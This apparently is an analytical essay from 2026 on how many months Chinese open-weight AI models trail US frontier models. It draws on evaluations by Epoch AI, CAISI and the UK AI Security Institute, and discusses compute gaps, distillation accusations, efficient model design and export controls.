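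The Chinese models of mid-2026 were also much more useful than R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue.

### How outside evaluators measured the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better.

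Epoch AI tested whether one model was significantly better than another by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating every score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, because a model can pass with a lower score than its rival. When Epoch AI required the model to score higher than its rival, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points also equals a little over six months, at 15 points a year. Six months is the better figure to compare with AI 2027, which makes no such allowance for statistical uncertainty in the Chinese company's favor.

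**CAISI.** CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, roughly level with GPT-5. It used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the probability that the model solves the task is

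p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

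In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

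The second kind was a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model has to break into without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best US models at hacking even when it came out.

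CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable US models finished it six and seven times. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

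The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* interpreted these results as consistent with the earlier estimate of four to seven months. The results alone don't show how many months K3 trails, because nobody reported which older US model it matched. In October, however, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI made for cyber tasks, according to its *Open-weight models*.

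### Why one model can have five different lags

GLM-5.2 shows how much the answer depends on the test.

| Test | US model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own assessment of its coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2.0 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| AISI, long cyber attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

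Developers choose which results to publish, and they prefer good ones. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and they included some that DeepSeek had not reported.

| Benchmark (% solved) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
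| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

On mathematics and science, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6, or better. Almost all of its eight-month lag comes from the last three rows.

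One explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests. Training a model on similar questions, or accidentally on the same ones, can raise its score without making it much more capable. The two software benchmarks support this explanation. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public one and 16 points behind on the private one, which no developer could have prepared for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared larger sets of public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

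But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models, since everything in the table scores above 90%, while the hacking and programming tests still leave room for a better model to score higher. The test in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, was also too easy. Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most produced one that worked perfectly. Kimi K3 cost $11.91 for the job and Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99, but the test could not show which was more capable.

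The lag grows further on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on its long simulated attacks, while V4 Pro's lag grew from five months to more than seven. A model fails a long attack if it gets stuck on any step, loses track of its plan or reaches its token limit. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep going. It treated the simulated-attack results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

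Errors in running a model can exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often rent open-weight models from cloud companies, some of which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. On the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

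Epoch AI and AISI also compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The distinction made little difference in 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Alibaba kept some models closed, but the best of these in Epoch AI's data was a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 released the same day. If Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed, the gap between open-weight and closed models will become a less reliable measure of the gap between Chinese and American ones.

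### Models that US companies held back

All these lags are measured from the day a company released its model, or at least let outsiders test it. AI 2027 counted OpenBrain's unreleased models too, and warned in a footnote on R1 and o1 that release dates make the lag look too short.

Public evidence supports the footnote. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, and R1 came out four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared the two models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, where R1 still had not fully caught up with o1-preview.

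Chinese companies also hold their models for a while before releasing them, so the gap between releases misstates the gap in ability only by the difference between the two delays. If a US company waits four months and a Chinese company waits one, a six-month gap between their releases means a nine-month gap in ability.

By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI first published o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025. That delay of about four months is not extreme. DeepSeek V3.2 came seven and a half months after o3's release but more than eleven months after o3's first results. The true lag is probably between the two, because OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

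Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only selected organizations access to it. Outsiders have published its scores, which is unusual for a restricted model. On the Chrome test in CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Comparing only public models would therefore understate GLM-5.2's distance from the best US model at writing exploits by almost half. On PortBench it would make little difference, since GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

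OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for a shorter time. It discussed the unreleased model's hacking ability on 7 August 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and began releasing it to a limited group on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so anyone testing it will underestimate OpenAI's capabilities, even if they use the right release date. CAISI and AISI avoid this problem by testing US models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off.

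In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its best models internally first, which also leaves the public with "an increasingly delayed understanding" of what AI can do. The real delay in mid-2026 was probably a few months. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. If leading US companies typically held models back two months longer than Chinese ones did, GLM-5.2's overall lag would rise from six months to eight. AI 2027 would then have understated China's lag by about two months, although nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait.

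### Did an open-weight model match Agent-0?

AI 2027 expected several public models, including an open-weight one, to match its fictional model Agent-0 by early 2026. No real model corresponds exactly to Agent-0, but two details allow a comparison. Agent-0 was trained with 10^27 operations, and it was the leading company's newest public model in late 2025.

No open-weight model was trained with nearly that much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to train V4 Pro, which is 1% of Agent-0's figure and half of GPT-4's. The largest estimate for a US model in the same data is 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. But the prediction was about what the models can do, and a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with less computing power.

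In terms of ability, the prediction came true a few months late. The best public model at the end of 2025 was GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 on the ECI, or 154.2 in its more expensive Pro version. The best open-weight model at the end of March 2026, Kimi K2.5, was about six points behind, and Kimi K2.6 came within three points in April. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in CAISI's overall assessment. If Agent-0 was only as good as GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, Kimi K2.6 had already passed it in April.

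The rest of the prediction was right on time, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed GPT-5.2 in February.

AI 2027 may have meant a more capable Agent-0 than this. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, though CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. By that standard, no Chinese model had matched even the mid-2025 agents that precede Agent-0 in the scenario, and some leading US models hadn't either.

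### The lag during 2026

The lag seems to have shrunk until about July and then grown again.

For the first half of the year, the evidence is mixed but mostly points to a smaller lag. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI's estimate fell from 8 months for V4 Pro in April to 6 months for GLM-5.2 in June, but CAISI changed its tests in between, which may explain some of the drop. Its July assessment no longer lists abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on the private PortBench.

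Epoch AI, by contrast, found that China fell slightly further behind. Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026, while the gap grew from about 7 points to 8. That increase is too small to mean much, and the data end before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, which are the main reason to think that China caught up somewhat by July.

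Most estimates from the autumn were higher. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the general lag at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven months.

The gap has widened most clearly on the Artificial Analysis index. In June, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5. In late September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. After the US restricted remote access to chips in November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Artificial Analysis changed its methods more than once during these months,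 and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, such as one for how often a model makes things up. But the gap doubled in six months, and the new tests are unlikely to explain all of that, because Anthropic also released several stronger models in that time.

Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of new obstacles, including tighter chip rentals and US companies' efforts to stop distillation. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models. Nobody had yet measured a nine-month lag across a broad set of tests.

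People overstated these changes. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. The next clear test is the Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview that Z.ai's co-founder promised by the end of 2026. If it arrives on the last day of the year, it will trail Anthropic's announcement by more than eight months.

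## Why the lag in models is smaller than the gap in compute

The AI Futures Project expected China to pool its chips in one national project and so stay three to six months behind the US. China has not pooled them, yet its best public models trailed by only about six months in mid-2026. Something else must have made up for its smaller share of the world's chips.

### Compute per company

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74M H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 1.25M to 2.19M, while Google DeepMind had about 1.58M and Anthropic 1.19M. OpenAI's total was 9% of the 20M H100e that chip companies had sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% because it counts only chips that were already running.

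Nobody has published a similar figure for a Chinese company, but spending allows a rough estimate for ByteDance, which is probably the largest. ByteDance planned to invest about $30 billion in 2026, and Chinese cloud companies together planned about $105 billion, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. If ByteDance's 29% share of that spending matched its share of the 2.8M H100e that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, including rented chips, it had about 0.8M.

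ByteDance needs many of those chips to recommend videos. Meta, which has a similar business, used roughly half of its compute for recommendations in mid-2025. The same split would leave ByteDance with 0.4M H100e for developing and running AI models.

| | AI Futures Project's forecast | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US developer's share of world compute | 15 to 20% | about 9% |
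| Largest Chinese developer's share | 10% | 2 to 4% |
| US developer's advantage | 1.5 to 2 times | 2 to 4 times |

ByteDance's share may have grown since. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the company might more than double its planned spending.

But Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, not ByteDance, made the Chinese models that came closest to the American ones, and start-ups like these have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, combined.

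Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need almost two years to reach the leader's present level. A lag of six months would mean the leader had less than twice as much compute. Companies like Z.ai therefore seem to get about five times as much out of their chips as this simple calculation predicts.

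### Distillation from US models

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The answers can show how to reason through a problem, write a program or use a tool, which a model would otherwise need expensive trial and error to learn. US companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid customers to build competing models this way. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

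In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

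OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a letter to a House committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying its models' written reasoning and now combined generated data, data cleaning and further training.

Anthropic's figures in September were much higher. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives totals for periods of different lengths, so the last column below shows daily averages.

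| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151M | May to July | 1.6M |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1M | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23M | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4M | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' methods, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

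The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer Global Times in June. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Computer Weekly noted that US developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. The charge of a double standard may be fair, but it is not a denial that the exchanges took place.

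The amount of data was large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At MiniMax's average of about 7,700 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's July exchanges would have provided 93 billion tokens, but those alleged in February would have provided little more than 1 billion. The case that DeepSeek relied on Claude was therefore much weaker in February than in September.

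Epoch AI's best evidence on the benefits of distillation comes from smaller models trained on R1's answers. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems in a school mathematics contest, compared with 80% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 29%, so a small model cannot learn everything this way. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. That saving could account for most of the fivefold advantage, and it need not account for all of it, since Chinese developers have not closed the whole gap.

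Distillation may explain less than it appears to. A model that reasons well usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it practices on tasks and learns from its own successes and failures, and the developer has to supply the compute for that. The exchange counts also don't show how much a model improved. Some of the traffic could also be the queries from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own users that China's internet regulator was investigating.

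If Z.ai's 17 days of exchanges were consecutive, they began no earlier than 15 June, the day before it released GLM-5.2. In that case, the exchanges could not have helped to train the model that CAISI placed six months behind, although Z.ai may have distilled American models earlier.

### Published methods and the cost of following

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, and many experiments fail. A company that already knows an approach works can skip some of those experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published limited information.

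Reasoning models spread similarly after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

Shared methods also shorten the lag that a gap in compute should cause. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that every developer learns them immediately. If the leader's compute also grows 3.4 times a year, the leader would improve as if its compute had grown tenfold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be one year behind, instead of the almost two years it would be if only compute grew. A threefold gain from other sources would cut the lag to six months, and that is well within what Epoch AI thinks distillation can provide.

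Methods take time to spread. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they are doing a lot of their own research. American companies also learn from the papers and open models that Chinese companies publish. This exchange therefore gives China no special advantage, but it prevents US companies from keeping most of their discoveries to themselves.

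The AI Futures Project expected both countries to tighten security, but it thought that measures strict enough to stop the leaks, such as isolating researchers on a military base without phones, would make many of them quit.

### Efficient design and training costs

Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce the compute their models need. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that they did so largely out of necessity.

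Training a mixture-of-experts model takes roughly six operations per token for every parameter in use, so one that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time takes about a tenth as much compute to train as an ordinary model of the same size. The saving is smaller for models of equal capability, because the ordinary model would usually be more capable than a mixture-of-experts model of its size.

Chinese labs have reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. In the standard design, this work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot developed a hybrid design that can handle texts of up to a million tokens with much less calculation and memory.

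A developer can lower a model's precision by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the parameters to a quarter, which also makes the model faster to run. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to work at 4 bits. But compressing a model too far makes it worse, as some research on Alibaba's models has found.

American companies can use all of these methods, and Chan noted that they and their chipmakers are also moving to 4-bit formats. Compressed attention and low precision save more when running a model than when training it. They help a Chinese company serve many users with few chips, but they can explain only a small part of the short lag unless US developers have been slow to adopt them.

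Epoch AI thinks smaller companies may have an advantage because they lose less money if a risky design fails in a training run. But some methods save more compute on larger models, which favors the companies with the most chips.

Reports of very low training costs have made Chinese efficiency look more extraordinary than it is. Early reports said DeepSeek had trained its model for $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cited a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The larger figure includes the servers that DeepSeek needed for its research and its other models. The $6 million figure is believable for the final training run alone. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 2.8 million hours for R1's 4 × 10^24 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

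### Researchers and rented chips

China has many excellent AI researchers. According to EconoTimes, the Carnegie Endowment found that 41% of sampled authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. Chan argues that Chinese researchers' published work shows innovation that distillation cannot explain.

It is hard to show that China's AI researchers are better than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so US companies can attract some of the best Chinese researchers. American companies also developed scaling laws, the first reasoning models and the transformer design behind today's language models. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which the AI Futures Project takes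 as a sign that OpenAI considers compute more important. Without its researchers, China would be much further behind, but the United States has strong researchers too, so talent does not explain why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies.

Chinese developers can train large models because they can rent chips. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to 90,000 H100s, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would need a little over three days to perform the 10^25 operations that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, and about five months for the speculative Grok 4 figure, which is fifty times as high.

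A company with a cluster like that has enough compute for a final training run but may still be short of it for experiments and serving customers. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asia and running them at home on Chinese chips.

The estimate for ByteDance and Epoch AI's comparison of company spending both already include rented chips. Renting narrows the compute gap, but the lag in models is still smaller than the gap that remains.

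### Do the controls slow Chinese models?

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project think that export controls hold Chinese developers back and could hold them back much further. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. It also argues that a lead in compute produces a lead in methods, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped the smuggling, renting and distillation.

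The AI Futures Project similarly forecast in 2025 that weak enforcement would leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 that shrank to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later.

The growth of American clusters supports them. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, and Epoch AI expects about the same growth in 2026. The stock of chips inside China probably grew by 60 to 85% that year. If Chinese developers' compute grew no faster than that, their compute gap with OpenAI more than doubled. At the illustrative rates used earlier, this would add four or five months to the lag. Rented compute may have grown faster and offset some of this. The lag seems to have increased after July, but by less than that so far.

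Chinese developers complain about the shortage. Z.ai's co-founder, Jie Tang, said the gap with American AI may be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled US chips "huge, really huge". Practitioners at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They also said that adapting models to Chinese chips took up a lot of engineers' time.

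Executives who want chips or subsidies have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but their companies act as if the shortage is real. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Blackwell-class chips abroad, and Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that they still relied on Nvidia.

The opposing argument is that scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient and less dependent on the United States. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued that the controls would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, and said that "China is right behind us." Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the shortage probably motivated many of the methods Chinese developers have published. Chan agrees that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term.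 Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

Graylin, a researcher at the Asia Society, adds that Chinese developers have reorganized their work around the chip shortage. Tightening export controls further may therefore achieve less than it once would have. If the US later relaxes them, China will keep the methods and supply chains it built in the meantime.

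This argument is more convincing for chips than for models. Hugging Face's evidence is mostly that Chinese innovation and US controls increased at the same time. Efficient methods also make each additional chip more useful, so a Chinese developer with efficient methods and more chips would be further ahead than one with efficient methods alone.

Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have had trouble paying for as many chips as their American competitors. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chan pointed out that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By late 2026, Beijing was also contributing to the shortage by keeping out H200s that Washington had approved.

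Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Distillation cannot directly supply abilities that US companies keep from the public. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, Chinese models should be much weaker in those abilities and should also do worse on long tasks that a model has to practice.

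GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on its long attacks. The distillation explanation predicts this pattern, but a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would also produce it.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so Z.ai could hardly have copied it directly. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. If so, Z.ai matched that ability in less than six months, though it may have learned something from Fable 5, the public model that followed in June. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months, placing GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best US models just before Mythos Preview.

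Researchers could test how much efficient design matters by training a published Chinese model from scratch on data that contains no answers from American models. If the new model performed about as well as the original, distillation would have added little.

Two policy changes will also provide evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers could collect from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind, unless their developers can get similar data from other US companies. From February 2027, the remote-access rule will limit access to rented chips. A new model takes months to train, so the rule's effects should appear later, probably from mid-2027.
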